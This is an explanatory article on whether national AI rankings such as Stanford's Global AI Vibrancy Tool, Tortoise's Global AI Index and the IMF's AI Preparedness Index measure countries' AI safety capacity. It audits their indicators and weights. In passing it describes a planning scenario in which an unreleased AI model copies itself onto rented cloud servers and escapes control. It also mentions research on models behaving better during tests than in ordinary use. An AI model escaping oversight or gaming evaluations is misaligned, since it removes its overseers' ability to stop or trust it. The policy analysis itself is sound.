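# Whether national AI rankings measure safety capacity

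## What a country AI index is and what national safety capacity means

Several organisations rank countries by their strength in artificial intelligence or their readiness to use it. Each ranking is based on a composite index, which combines many measurements, such as patents, investment, internet speed or the number of AI laws, into one score per country. Governments quote the results, and some use them to set targets. A country near the top has usually done well at attracting money and talent and publishing research. It may or may not be able to test a dangerous AI system, contain one that fails, or order a company to withdraw one. Whether a ranking reflects those abilities at all depends on what its makers chose to measure.

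### How makers turn measurements into a rank

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, wrote the standard guide to building composite indicators, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), with the European Commission's research centre. The handbook sets out ten steps, and a few of them matter most.

The makers begin by choosing indicators. An indicator is one measured quantity, such as the number of AI patents a country's inventors obtain in a year. Makers usually gather related indicators into groups called pillars. Often nobody has data on the thing that matters, so the makers use a proxy, something countable that stands in for it. In the OECD's example, if nobody knows how many employees use a computer at work, a maker can count how many have access to one.

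Patents come in thousands and investment in dollars, so nobody can add them up as they are. The makers first have to normalise them, which means putting them all on one scale. A common method is min-max normalisation, which Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024), in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, use for Stanford University's country ranking:

normalised value = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

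The lowest country gets 0, the highest gets 100, and the rest fall in between in proportion. Two weighted averages then produce the total:

pillar score = sum of (indicator weight × normalised value) ÷ sum of indicator weights

total score = sum of (pillar weight × pillar score) ÷ sum of pillar weights

Take an invented index of thirty countries with two pillars, industry and oversight. Industry holds two indicators, patents with a weight of 2 and private investment with a weight of 1. Oversight holds only one, the number of people who test AI systems for the government. Across the thirty countries patents run from 0 to 2,000, investment from 0 to $50 billion and testers from 0 to 200. Two of the countries come out like this:

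| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents | 1,600, normalised to 80 | 400, normalised to 20 |
| Private investment | $10 billion, normalised to 20 | $25 billion, normalised to 50 |
| Industry pillar | (2 × 80 + 1 × 20) ÷ 3 = 60 | (2 × 20 + 1 × 50) ÷ 3 = 30 |
| Government testers (oversight pillar) | 20, normalised to 10 | 160, normalised to 80 |
| Total if industry counts four times as much as oversight | 50 | 40 |
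| Total if both pillars count equally | 35 | 55 |

Country A wins by ten points under one set of weights and loses by twenty under the other, and the two countries tie when industry carries 70% of the total. The result can therefore depend on who picks the weights, normally a handful of people using their judgement. For the Stanford ranking, Fattorini and colleagues had four senior team members each assign weights and then took the median. They also let website users change the weights. According to the OECD, some statisticians object to composite scores for this reason and would stop at a table of separate indicators, while defenders reply that a single score captures something real and attracts attention from the press and policymakers.

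Min-max normalisation also ties every country's mark to the leader's, so if a third country jumped to 8,000 patents, A's mark for patents would fall from 80 to 20 even if its own patent count stayed the same. Fattorini and colleagues fill gaps in the data with the median of the other countries, which gives a middling mark to a country whose figure is missing. Averaging lets strength in one pillar make up for weakness in another, so A gets a respectable total of 50 despite a 10 for oversight. Some other ways of averaging allow less of this.

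Omission matters most here because leaving out a pillar has the same effect on the total as giving it a weight of zero. If the makers had never thought of an oversight pillar, A would score 60 and B would score 30, and readers of the ranking could not tell that anything was missing. The OECD warns that composite scores can lead to bad policy when their makers ignore dimensions of performance that are hard to measure. It advises makers to decide first what would be desirable to measure and only then look at which data exist. Makers of AI indices have strong practical reasons to start from the data instead, because ready-made tables exist for patents and investment but not for a government's ability to contain a failing AI system.

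### Who makes the indices, and for whom

The idea dates from 2017, when the Stanford computer scientist Yoav Shoham, in *Towards the AI Index* (2017), wanted to give public debate about AI a factual basis, including the debate over whether AI threatens jobs, worsens bias or unfairly concentrates knowledge and wealth. His AI Index appeared that November. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017), its organisers compared it with gross domestic product and the S&P 500 share index, and it tracked at least 18 data series, including academic papers, course enrolment, startups and job openings. Google, Microsoft, the Chinese company Toutiao and a long-term Stanford study of AI funded it.

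This first edition did not rank countries. Its "AI Vibrancy Index" combined trends in universities and industry to show how lively AI was as a field, according to *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Shoham himself found the report too centred on the United States. Stanford's ranking of countries came later. Fattorini and colleagues, including Shoham, trace the idea of a country-level index to his 2017 proposal.

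*The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, written by Puerta Pereira for the Portulans Institute, describes nine of the indices that existed by 2025. It groups them by whether they cover the development and adoption of AI, its governance, or both.

| Index | Maker | Group | One overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool | Stanford University | Development | Yes |
| Government AI Readiness Index | Oxford Insights, a consultancy | Development | Yes |
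| AI Preparedness Index | International Monetary Fund | Development | Yes |
| AI Watch Index | European Commission's Joint Research Centre | Development | No |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation | Governance | Yes |
| AI and Democratic Values Index | Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group | Governance | Yes |
| AI Index Report | Stanford University | Both | No |
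| Global AI Index | Tortoise Media, a news company | Both | Yes |
| Latin American AI Index | CENIA, a Chilean research centre, and the UN's economic commission for the region | Both | Yes |

Stanford appears twice in the survey, once with a ranking and once without. The indexes also differ in their intended readers. Fattorini and colleagues write for policymakers, industry leaders, researchers and the general public, while Oxford Insights addresses officials who want to use AI in public services. More indexes have appeared since the survey. The OECD (2026) released one in February 2026 for governments that want to measure their national AI capabilities, and WITSA (2026), an alliance of technology industry associations, published one covering 128 economies.

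Safety capacity does not clearly fit into this division. Puerta Pereira says the development group covers research output, skills, infrastructure and institutional readiness, while the governance group covers law, ethics and human rights. The one tool in his survey that is mainly about AI safety, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests language models rather than countries. The Future of Life Institute's similarly named *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies.

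A score is valid to the degree that it reflects what it is named after, so a competitiveness index or a ranking of AI investment can be fully valid without measuring safety. Readers misinterpret such a ranking when they treat it as a grade for how well a country handles AI in general.

### The four parts of safety capacity

National safety capacity is a country's ability to find, prevent and respond to serious harm from AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an advanced AI model that its developer has not yet released copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Preparing for this involves working out who would notice, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers that agency would need to stop the model. A government can do this now without predicting whether or when such an event will happen.

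Evaluation capacity is the staff, computing power, methods and access to models that a country needs to test AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour. A safety institute, a state-backed body that tests advanced AI systems, uses this capacity when it obtains a model before release and checks whether it would help a user build a biological weapon. Without access to unreleased models, even skilled testers can study only what the public already has.

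Incident response consists of the channels, duties and teams for reporting, investigating and containing AI failures. California's law SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's RAISE Act sets a limit of 72 hours for safety incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Both duties are in state law, so an index maker who read only federal statutes would give the United States no credit for them. Incident response also requires someone to receive the reports and know what to do with them.

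Safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, controllable and aligned with what people intend. For example, a university group might work out how to tell whether a model behaves better during tests than in ordinary use. A count of AI papers combines this work with research that isn't about safety, such as making the same model faster.

Authority to act is the legal power to demand information about an AI system, or to delay, restrict or withdraw it. In the runaway-model scenario, it would be the power to get access to the cloud provider and order a shutdown.

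These parts depend on each other, so an average is a poor measure of them. Mengesha and colleagues listed 65 government capabilities and rated 13 of them against a set of crisis scenarios. In some scenarios where people lose control of an AI system, as many as 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so lacking any one of those 12 would defeat the whole response. The research team made the ratings itself, with at most two for each capability, and puts little weight on the exact numbers, but the reasoning is sound. A country with perfect marks on three parts but no authority to stop anything would average 75 out of 100, even though the model would keep running in this scenario.

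Mengesha and colleagues also distinguish a capability, which is something a government must be able to do, from capacity, which is how much of that ability a particular government has. They map the capabilities and leave the audit of capacity for later work.

### What safety capacity is not

Indices often contain something that sounds like safety capacity, most likely "responsible AI". In the Stanford ranking, Fattorini and colleagues take the term to cover data governance, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and safety, and transparency, among others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has since added human agency, environmental sustainability, and human oversight and contestability. Human oversight in particular overlaps with safety, but a country can have a strict privacy regulator and a national programme against biased hiring software while employing nobody who could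 tell whether a new model is dangerous. When an index combines all these topics into one score, nobody can recover the safety part from it.

Cybersecurity is closer to safety capacity. It protects computers, networks and data from attackers, and a national team that handles computer emergencies would be useful in many AI incidents. Puerta Pereira's survey lists a cybersecurity indicator in both the Oxford Insights and the Latin American index. But an AI system can cause harm without being attacked. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. A medical AI system that injures a patient by recommending the wrong dose fits this definition, and a firewall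 would not prevent that error.

Another indicator is whether a country has an AI law or strategy. Index makers like it because anyone can look it up, but it distinguishes countries less and less. The policy chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that the number of countries with formal strategies is still growing, especially among lower-income economies. According to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the second Global Index on Responsible AI compared 135 countries and found that many of those adopting strategies and laws still lack the institutions and enforcement tools to protect people.

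The World Internet Conference study also examined public information on 24 countries, without ranking them, and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. Fewer than 30% of the countries, so at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for control over deployment. An index that counted only institutions would have made these countries look much better prepared than they were.

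Laws matter for one of the four parts, authority to act, because that authority exists only where a law grants it. But a law that subsidises data centres and a law that lets a regulator withdraw a model each add one to a count of AI laws, so the index maker has to read the statutes to tell which ones grant authority.

### The audit rule

The same rule applies to every index below. For each of the four parts, there are three possible findings:

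- Measured directly: the makers record the thing itself, or an ingredient that the definition names, such as testing staff, a duty to report incidents or a power to withdraw a system.
- Measured by a proxy: they record something that tends to go with it but can change without it.
- Absent: the part could appear or vanish and no indicator would be likely to move.

The finding rests on what the makers count, whatever name they give the pillar.

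Suppose an index contains the indicator "Does the country have a public body with AI safety in its mandate?", scored 100 for yes and 0 for no. The indicator is a proxy for evaluation capacity, since such a body probably employs some testers. But if the government cut the body from 200 testers to five, the score would stay at 100. The indicator does not cover the other three parts of safety capacity, which are incident reports, research and legal powers, and a body with "safety" in its mandate may have none of them.

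A better version of the indicator would count the testers. If 0 to 200 testers were converted to a score from 0 to 100, the same cut would lower the country's score from 100 to 2.5. Evaluation capacity would then qualify as measured directly, but only through staff numbers, without computing power, methods or access to models. The indicator's weight also needs checking, because in an index of fifty equally weighted indicators, losing nearly all the testing staff would lower the country's total by less than two points.

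## Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool

The audit begins with Stanford University's country ranking because every indicator and weight behind its November 2024 edition is public. For that edition, Fattorini and colleagues scored 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight pillars, using data for 2023. They define vibrancy as how much AI activity and development a country has and how much impact the technology has there. The United States came first with 70.06 points out of 100, followed by China with 40.17, the United Kingdom with 27.21 and India with 25.54. In the tool's per-capita view, Luxembourg leads with 46.84 and the United States drops to third.

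*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) presented an earlier, simpler composite score from Stanford. The score had only three pillars and averaged whatever indicators a country had data for instead of filling the gaps with a median.

### What earns a country points

The eight pillar weights of the 2024 edition add up to 35.

| Pillar | Weight | Share of total score | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
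| Research and development | 10 | 28.57% | Papers, citations, patents, AI models, software projects |
| Economy | 8 | 22.86% | Investment, new companies, hiring, skills, migration of talent |
| Infrastructure | 6 | 17.14% | Semiconductor exports, supercomputers, internet speed |
| Policy and governance | 4 | 11.43% | National strategy, AI laws, mentions of AI in parliament |
| Responsible AI | 2 | 5.71% | Papers at six conferences |
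| Education | 2 | 5.71% | AI degree programmes taught in English |
| Public opinion | 2 | 5.71% | Social media posts about AI and their tone |
| Diversity | 1 | 2.86% | Balance of women and men among people with AI skills |

Research, the economy and infrastructure make up 69% of the score. To find out what a single indicator is worth, one multiplies its share of the pillar by the pillar's share of the total. Private investment has 15.87% of the economy pillar, which has 22.86% of the total, so private investment accounts for 3.6% of a country's score. The same calculation gives these results for some of the others:

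| Indicator | Share of its pillar | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|
| Exports of semiconductor parts | 27.03% | 4.6% |
| Having a national AI strategy | 38.46% | 4.4% |
| AI laws passed | 38.46% | 4.4% |
| Internet speed | 21.62% | 3.7% |
| Private investment in AI | 15.87% | 3.6% |
| AI patents | 11.43% | 3.3% |
| Positive social media sentiment about AI | 39.13% | 2.2% |
| Responsible-AI papers at the NeurIPS conference | 21.74% | 1.2% |

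The tool gives internet speed three times the weight of responsible-AI papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It gives having a national AI strategy more weight than private investment, although the strategy indicator is a yes-or-no question that the Stanford team answers by searching the web. As long as some other country in the ranking still has no strategy, a government that publishes its first one goes from 0 to 100 on this indicator and gains 4.4 points overall, whether or not it carries the strategy out. In the ranking for 2023, 4.4 points separated Singapore in tenth place (18.15) from France in sixth (22.54).

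Fattorini and colleagues note that the countries below the leaders have similar scores, so a slight change in the weights can reorder them. They advise readers to treat those ranks flexibly.

The tool lists three of its 42 indicators but gives them zero weight in the ranking because fewer than 40% of the countries had data for them in 2023. The team also considered the share of businesses that use AI but dropped it because too few countries had surveys. To include an indicator, the team requires broad coverage and yearly updates, among other things. These requirements are hard for any measure of safety capacity to meet while few governments publish anything about it.

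### The Responsible AI pillar counts papers

Each of the six indicators in the Responsible AI pillar is the number of papers on responsible AI that a country's researchers submitted to one conference. The conferences are NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, which cover AI in general, and AIES and FAccT, which specialise in the ethics and fairness of AI.

According to Fattorini and colleagues, the people who set the weights considered responsible AI relatively important for a country's vibrancy, but gave it a low weight because the data were thin and covered some nations better than others. They also worried about overlap, since a responsible-AI paper may already count as a conference publication in the research pillar. They kept the responsible AI pillar partly to underline the topic's importance and partly to encourage other researchers to contribute better indicators. One gap they name is how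 far businesses put responsible AI into practice.

This explanation is candid, and it is sensible to give a poor indicator a low weight to limit the damage it does. But responsible AI then counts for little in the score because it is poorly measured, regardless of how much it matters. Readers who see the 5.71% weight in a published breakdown will probably take it as a judgement of importance.

The worry about overlap looks justified. The four general conferences account for 72% of the pillar's weight. *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index Report, reports that responsible-AI papers made up about 8% of the papers each of these conferences accepted in 2025. The share has stayed roughly flat since 2019. A country that sends many AI papers of any kind to these conferences will therefore tend to do well on the Responsible AI pillar too, so the pillar adds less new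 information than its name suggests.

Safety research is only part of what the pillar counts. Stanford HAI uses keywords to sort papers accepted at the same six conferences by subject, and a paper can fall under more than one. In 2023, the year of the ranking, 276 of 992 responsible-AI papers concerned security and safety. The rest dealt only with fairness, privacy or transparency. If the papers behind the ranking had a similar mix, security and safety research accounted for about 1.6% of the total score. This figure is too high for safety research alone, because it includes work on protecting AI systems from attackers.

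The proportion has since grown to 641 of 1,521 papers in 2025, and security and safety is now the largest of the four subjects. But a country's score on the pillar would be the same if all its papers were about biased hiring software.

Paper counts can also change faster than a country's abilities do. The number of accepted responsible-AI papers from the United States fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while the number from China rose from 322 to 812. Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's overall lead in AI publishing. But China already had that lead in 2023, so it does not explain why the counts reversed in a single year.

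If the pillar used one combined count for all six conferences and the lowest country had no papers, this swing would lower the United States from 100 to 49 on the pillar and raise China from 41 to 100. American researchers probably did not lose half their ability to make AI systems responsible within a year. Under the 2024 weights, the American total would drop by 2.9 points and the Chinese total would gain 3.4, which would not close a 30-point gap between the two countries. Lower in the ranking, where nine points separate third place from tenth, a swing of three points could move a country several places.

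The pillar also leaves out some safety work, an omission that particularly affects state bodies. A country's count doesn't increase when a government institute tests a new model and publishes the results on its own website, or when a company does safety research in-house and doesn't publish it.

### What users can change with the sliders

Stanford responds to arguments about weights by letting users set their own. Each pillar and indicator has a slider from 0 to 10. A user who thinks the default ranking neglects responsibility can raise the Responsible AI pillar from 2 to 10. This brings the total of the pillar weights to 43 and raises Responsible AI's share from 5.7% to 23%.

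Conference papers then count four times as much in the ranking as before. Setting the other seven pillars to zero would rank countries by responsible-AI papers alone. The sliders can only reweight data the team has already collected, and it has collected none on testing staff, incident reports or powers to withdraw a model. No slider separates safety papers from fairness papers either, because the indicators divide papers by conference rather than by subject.

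The sliders are still useful because they let readers check whether a country's rank changes under different weights, which few other indices allow. But headlines normally report the rank under the default weights, and most of their readers will never open the tool.

### A safety institute worth no points

Fattorini and colleagues explain Britain's third place partly by its political engagement with AI. They cite the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in 2023, and its early decision to set up a safety institute. They also mention summits in discussing South Korea and France. The tool's 42 indicators include neither summits nor safety institutes.

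Britain's score would have been almost the same if it had never founded its institute, and hiring more people to work there would not raise it. The institute's one likely effect on the score is through mentions of AI in parliamentary proceedings, which are worth up to 2.6% of the total. Britain had more of these mentions in 2023 than any other country, and some may well have concerned the summit or the institute.

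This matters more because Stanford HAI says its *Global AI Vibrancy Tool*, the website that hosts the ranking, identifies "key national indicators to guide policy decisions". An official who followed the indicators would find reasons to publish a strategy, attract investors and buy a supercomputer, but no reason to pay for a testing team.

Missing data are a weaker reason to leave out safety institutes than to leave out business practices. A country without a safety institute can be scored as zero rather than treated as missing data. The team already searches the web for national strategies and could do the same for institutes. Stanford HAI also devotes part of its 2026 chapter to the world's safety institutes. A yes-or-no indicator would be crude, for the reasons given with the audit rule, but it would at least change when a government founded or closed an institute.

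### Public worry lowers the score

The public opinion pillar is based on social media. Its largest indicator is net sentiment, the difference between positive and negative mentions of AI, on a scale from −100 to +100. This indicator makes up 2.2% of the total score, more than the share given to all the papers at any one of the six conferences. Other things being equal, a country where people complain about AI ranks lower than one where they praise it.

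Fattorini and colleagues include this indicator because public attitudes influence how readily a country adopts AI. That is reasonable for a measure of vibrancy, but the indicator could easily mislead as a guide to safety. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends wrong doses and patients complain about it online. Their complaints lower the country's score, even though they are an early warning that a government with good incident response would want to hear.

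The net effect is harder to predict because the pillar's other two indicators, which have a combined weight of 3.5%, measure volume regardless of tone. They count a country's posts about AI and its share of the worldwide conversation, so an angry public could in principle raise the total. The team would have preferred opinion surveys but found that pollsters did not repeat them every year and changed the questions.

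Sentiment counts for more in the Policy, Governance, and Public Engagement Index, one of the three smaller rankings that Stanford makes from the same data. This index combines the policy and public opinion pillars. At the default weights, social media activity makes up a third of it, and net sentiment alone makes up 13%. The United States led the index for 2023 with 63.14, ahead of Britain with 60.21 and Belgium with 55.92. A reader could easily mistake the index for a ranking of how well countries govern AI.

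These three smaller rankings cover innovation, economic competitiveness, and policy and governance. None of them includes Responsible AI or its six paper counts, so a minister who looked only at the governance ranking would miss even the thin evidence on responsibility that goes into the main score.

### The edition of November 2025

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej et al., 2025) extended the data through 2024 and reduced the set of indicators. The news site AI Spectrum India reports that the number used for scoring fell from 42 to 23. Stanford also merged its indicators of education, workforce and diversity into a new pillar called Talent, which reduced the number of pillars from eight to seven. Responsible AI, policy and governance, and public opinion all remained pillars. As of November 2026, the 2025 edition was still current.

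The United States again came first with 78.60 points, ahead of China with 36.95 and India with 21.59, according to the news site Aigazine. The American lead over China grew from about 30 points in the previous edition to almost 42.

| Country | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70.06 (1st) | 78.60 (1st) |
| China | 40.17 (2nd) | 36.95 (2nd) |
| India | 25.54 (4th) | 21.59 (3rd) |

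India moved up although its score fell by almost four points, and Britain dropped out of the top three. AI Spectrum India presents the result as a climb from seventh place, but the 2024 paper ranked India fourth. Stanford may have recalculated the earlier year with the new indicators, which would explain the difference. The two editions measure different things, so the published totals don't show how much of India's rise or Britain's fall came from events in those countries and how much from the change of method.

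The percentages calculated above apply only to the 2024 edition, because the new edition drops almost half the indicators, which changes the weight of each one left. AI Spectrum India describes the 23 remaining indicators as highly comparable across countries. Comparability is useful in a ranking, but insisting on it tends to favor measures that every country already reports, and not all countries yet report how many AI testers their governments have.

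### Safety in the annual report

Much of the safety evidence that Stanford leaves out of the ranking appears in its annual AI Index Report, which does not rank countries overall. The same institute produces both, so it knows about this evidence and considers it worth publishing.

Stanford HAI's report tracks incidents mainly through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The number of incidents recorded each year stayed below 100 until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Human editors review each submission, which improves the quality of the records but skews them towards English-language media and cases that attracted attention. The OECD's automated monitor, which collects reports from news sources in many languages, found 435 incidents in January 2026 alone.

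Stanford would be wrong to turn these incident counts into a country indicator, because they measure a mixture of harm and openness. If more incidents meant a lower score, English-speaking countries would lose points for having a press that the databases' editors can read, and a government could improve its rank by discouraging reports. A measure of incident response would also need data on what governments do after an incident is reported, which neither database records.

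The report has some evidence on incident response, but only for companies. In a survey by Stanford and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents, the same share as the year before. The proportion that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% in 2024 to 18% in 2025, while the proportion that saw a need for improvement rose from 13% to 21%. These are self-assessments, and the survey did not cover China. The results give some reason to doubt that companies can handle AI failures without outside help, which makes the lack of a comparable figure for governments more serious.

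Stanford HAI also examines how developers report safety tests. It compared seven leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all the developers published results on standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and programming. For nine standard tests of safety and responsibility, most results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results for more than two. Stanford HAI adds that the companies do test their models internally, but they seldom publish the results in a form that lets outsiders compare models.

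A national testing team could fill part of this gap by running the same tests on every model. It would need access that companies do not always give, and developers are disclosing less. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on how much they reveal about their models, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

This evidence would be difficult to add to the current ranking. Five of the seven models came from American companies, one from a Chinese company and one from a French company. The other 33 countries in the ranking would have no value, and Stanford's usual method would give each of them the median of those three countries' values. Brazil's score for publishing safety tests, for example, would be based on what OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral had done.

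Fattorini and colleagues say that country-level data on responsible AI are scarce. UNESCO runs an assessment of national readiness that Stanford HAI considers the most comprehensive international effort of its kind. However, the United States, China and much of Western Europe have not taken part. For privacy and bias, Stanford HAI uses country scores from the Global Index on Responsible AI. Those data, which researchers gathered between November 2023 and February 2024, would not meet the ranking's requirement of yearly updates.

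### The four-part audit

The 2024 edition does not measure evaluation capacity. Its infrastructure pillar includes supercomputers, and testers need computing power, but a government could hire or dismiss testers without changing the number of supercomputers in the country.

The tool does not measure incident response either. A law requiring companies to report incidents would add one to its count of AI laws, as any AI law would. But governments can set up or close reporting channels and investigation teams without passing a law, and doing so would probably not change any indicator.

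The number of laws a country passes is a weak proxy for its authority to act. Fattorini and colleagues cite 23 American laws passed since 2017 as evidence of a proactive stance on regulation, but the count doesn't show whether any of them allows an official to stop a dangerous system. The ranking also uses one calendar year of data at a time, so a law appears to earn points only in the year it passes, although the powers it grants stay in force.

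Safety research has a proxy too, in the six paper counts.

| Part of safety capacity | Finding | Nearest indicator | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation capacity | Absent | None | 0% |
| Incident response | Absent | None | 0% |
| Safety research | Measured by a proxy | Responsible-AI papers at six conferences | 5.7% |
| Authority to act | Measured by a weak proxy | Number of AI laws passed | 4.4% |

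The two proxies together account for about 10 of the 100 points, and a country could earn all of them with papers on fairness and laws that subsidise data centres.

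## Rankings of investment and economic readiness: Tortoise, the IMF and WITSA

Stanford's ranking has a Responsible AI pillar, though it only counts papers. Three other country indices have no such pillar. Tortoise Media, a British news company, ranks countries by their investment, innovation and implementation of AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) scores how ready countries' economies are to adopt it. WITSA, the alliance of technology industry associations, scores how much of an AI industry countries have built. An index with any of these aims could reasonably leave safety out, but all three contain a component whose name suggests oversight: "operating environment" at Tortoise, "regulation and ethics" at the IMF, and "security and sovereignty" at WITSA.

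### Tortoise's Global AI Index

Tortoise first published its ranking in 2019. Its editor Alexi Mostrous said that the 2024 edition "shows who's winning in AI, who's losing, and why", in a press release carried by the trade website Security Informed. That edition covered 83 countries with 122 indicators. Puerta Pereira describes its seven sub-pillars as follows:

| Pillar | Sub-pillar | What Tortoise measures |
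|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Talent | AI scientists and professionals, activity on software platforms |
| Implementation | Infrastructure | Supercomputers, role in semiconductor manufacturing, access to advanced chips |
| Implementation | Operating environment | AI in legislation, public trust in AI, mobility of AI workers |
| Innovation | Research | Publications, quality of universities, new large AI models |
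| Innovation | Development | Open-source models, patents |
| Investment | Government strategy | Spending commitments and national strategies |
| Investment | Commercial ecosystem | AI companies, private investment, purchases of startups |

The total is a weighted sum of the sub-pillar scores, and readers can't change the weights as they can on Stanford's website.

Tortoise's final score combines scale, a country's absolute AI capacity, with intensity, its capacity relative to its population or economy. Canada, for example, has announced more public money for AI than Singapore, but less per person. Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 1st for government strategy in Global AI Index 2024* (2024) reports that Singapore announced US$743 million over five years and Canada about US$1.77 billion in its 2024 budget. With about 6 million people in Singapore and 41 million in Canada, that comes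 to roughly $124 per person in Singapore and $43 in Canada. Measuring intensity helps explain how Singapore could come third in the 2024 ranking, five places above Canada.

The operating environment sub-pillar comes closest to measuring governance, but two of its three parts are about how easily a country can attract and use AI. Worker mobility helps companies recruit, and public trust makes AI systems easier to introduce, whether or not the systems deserve that trust. The third part, AI in legislation, is more relevant to a government's authority to act, but it probably has the same weakness as Stanford's count of AI laws, which doesn't show what powers the laws grant.

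The government strategy score depends heavily on what governments announce. In 2024 Tortoise ranked Saudi Arabia first in this sub-pillar, ahead of the United States and Canada, and the country rose from 31st to 14th place overall. Joe White, who co-wrote the index, attributed the rise mainly to the $40 billion that the Saudi government said it would put into AI, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy* (2024). But his co-author Serena Cesareo told the newspaper that it was "still unclear what they want to do with that money".

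The other Saudi results were uneven. EnterpriseAM's *Global AI index sees Saudi AI industry leading Arab world* reports that the country came 10th on scale, 24th on intensity and 7th for its commercial ecosystem, but only 60th for talent. It also lagged on operating environment, according to Arab News. A large funding pledge could evidently make up for considerable weakness elsewhere.

A total like this would not show a safety budget. If Saudi Arabia moved $1 billion of its pledge from data centres to testing AI systems, the total would still be $40 billion.

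A sixth edition followed in 2025, as Comland's *Global AI Index 2025* notes, and carries the name of the British weekly The Observer. It covers 93 countries with 108 indicators and keeps the seven sub-pillars, Taiwan News reports. The United States, China, Singapore and Britain held the first four places, while the United Arab Emirates entered the top ten and India dropped out. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *New Global AI Ranking Places Britain 4th Place*, the new edition defines government strategy as planned spending in areas such as training, research and infrastructure. None of the measures that Puerta Pereira lists for 2024 or Quantum Zeitgeist lists for 2025 concerns safety institutes or safety spending.

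African Manager's *Tunisia drops to 85th place in Global AI Index* almost certainly mistakes ranks among the 93 countries for scores out of 100 in the index's detailed results. It reports that Tunisia scored 7 overall, but 90 for scale and 82 for intensity. The overall score combines scale and intensity, so two such high scores could hardly produce a 7. The article also lists government strategy among Tunisia's strengths, with 88, and calls research the weakest area, with 44. Tunisia probably ranked 88th for government strategy, and research was probably its strongest area.

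Tortoise's choice of topics follows an older pattern. *Global indicators and AI policy* (Erkkilä, 2023) examined seven indices, including Tortoise's, and found that the new AI rankings closely resemble earlier rankings of economic competitiveness. Makers borrow concepts from each other and reuse the same data. Three of the older rankings, on competitiveness, innovation and talent, took 87% of their data from the same ten organisations. Erkkilä argues that this habit limits what the new rankings can measure and leads their makers to present AI policy as a contest for talent and growth, which crowds out alternatives such as AI ethics. He studies how makers build and describe their indices but does not test whether any government dropped a policy because of a ranking. His point about data is convincing, because a maker who relies on existing data can include only what somebody has already measured.

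### The IMF's AI Preparedness Index

The IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* scores 174 countries from 0 to 1 as of 2023, using only existing data from eight institutions. The IMF normalises each indicator with the min-max formula, averages the indicators within each of four dimensions, and then averages the dimensions, so each dimension contributes a quarter of the total.

| Dimension | Examples of indicators |
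|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Internet users, telephone lines, cost of access, secure servers, reliability of the post |
| Human capital and labour market policies | Schooling, science graduates, flexible wages, retraining, social protection |
| Innovation and economic integration | Research spending, publications and patents on new technologies, credit, tariffs |
| Regulation and ethics | Adaptability of law to digital business, government effectiveness, voice and accountability |

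The IMF's stated purpose is to assess how prepared countries are to adopt AI, regardless of who leads in inventing it. This explains some otherwise odd choices. For example, it includes the postal service because reliable deliveries matter for online shopping, which generates data for AI and encourages companies to build digital infrastructure.

The difference in purpose also changes which countries score well. Fortune IAS Circle (2025), an Indian coaching website for civil service exams, lists scores on the IMF's index of 0.80 for Singapore, 0.78 for Denmark and 0.77 for the United States. China, second in both the Stanford and Tortoise rankings, is 31st with 0.63. The website ranks India 72nd and Bangladesh 113th, although the IMF advises against using the index for ranking because several indicators record people's perceptions.

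The IMF considers some of the harm AI could do. When it released the index in June 2024, it warned that AI could eliminate millions of jobs and widen inequality, according to The Express Tribune's *IMF releases AI preparedness index for 174 countries* (2024). The labour dimension accordingly includes retraining and the share of people with social protection. These would help workers who lose their jobs to an AI system that works as intended, but they would not help a government find or stop a dangerous one.

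None of the three indicators under "Regulation and ethics" is specific to AI, although the name sounds much closer to safety. All three are based on surveys of perceptions. One, which the IMF takes from the World Economic Forum, measures how well a country's legal framework adapts to digital business models. The other two, listed as a single entry in the IMF's table, are government effectiveness and voice and accountability. Government effectiveness covers matters such as the quality of public services and the civil service. Voice and accountability covers citizens' ability to choose their government and speak freely.

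No indicator in this dimension records whether a country has an AI regulator, an AI law or even ethical principles for AI. The IMF reasons that good governance is critical for effective regulation and ethical oversight of AI. That may be true, since a government that cannot run a tax office will probably struggle to supervise AI companies. But an effective government can also choose not to supervise them, and its score would not show that.

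The legal data may also be old. The IMF uses the latest available year for each indicator, and its link for legal adaptability leads to a series covering 2017 to 2019. If the index used that series, the answers predate ChatGPT by at least three years.

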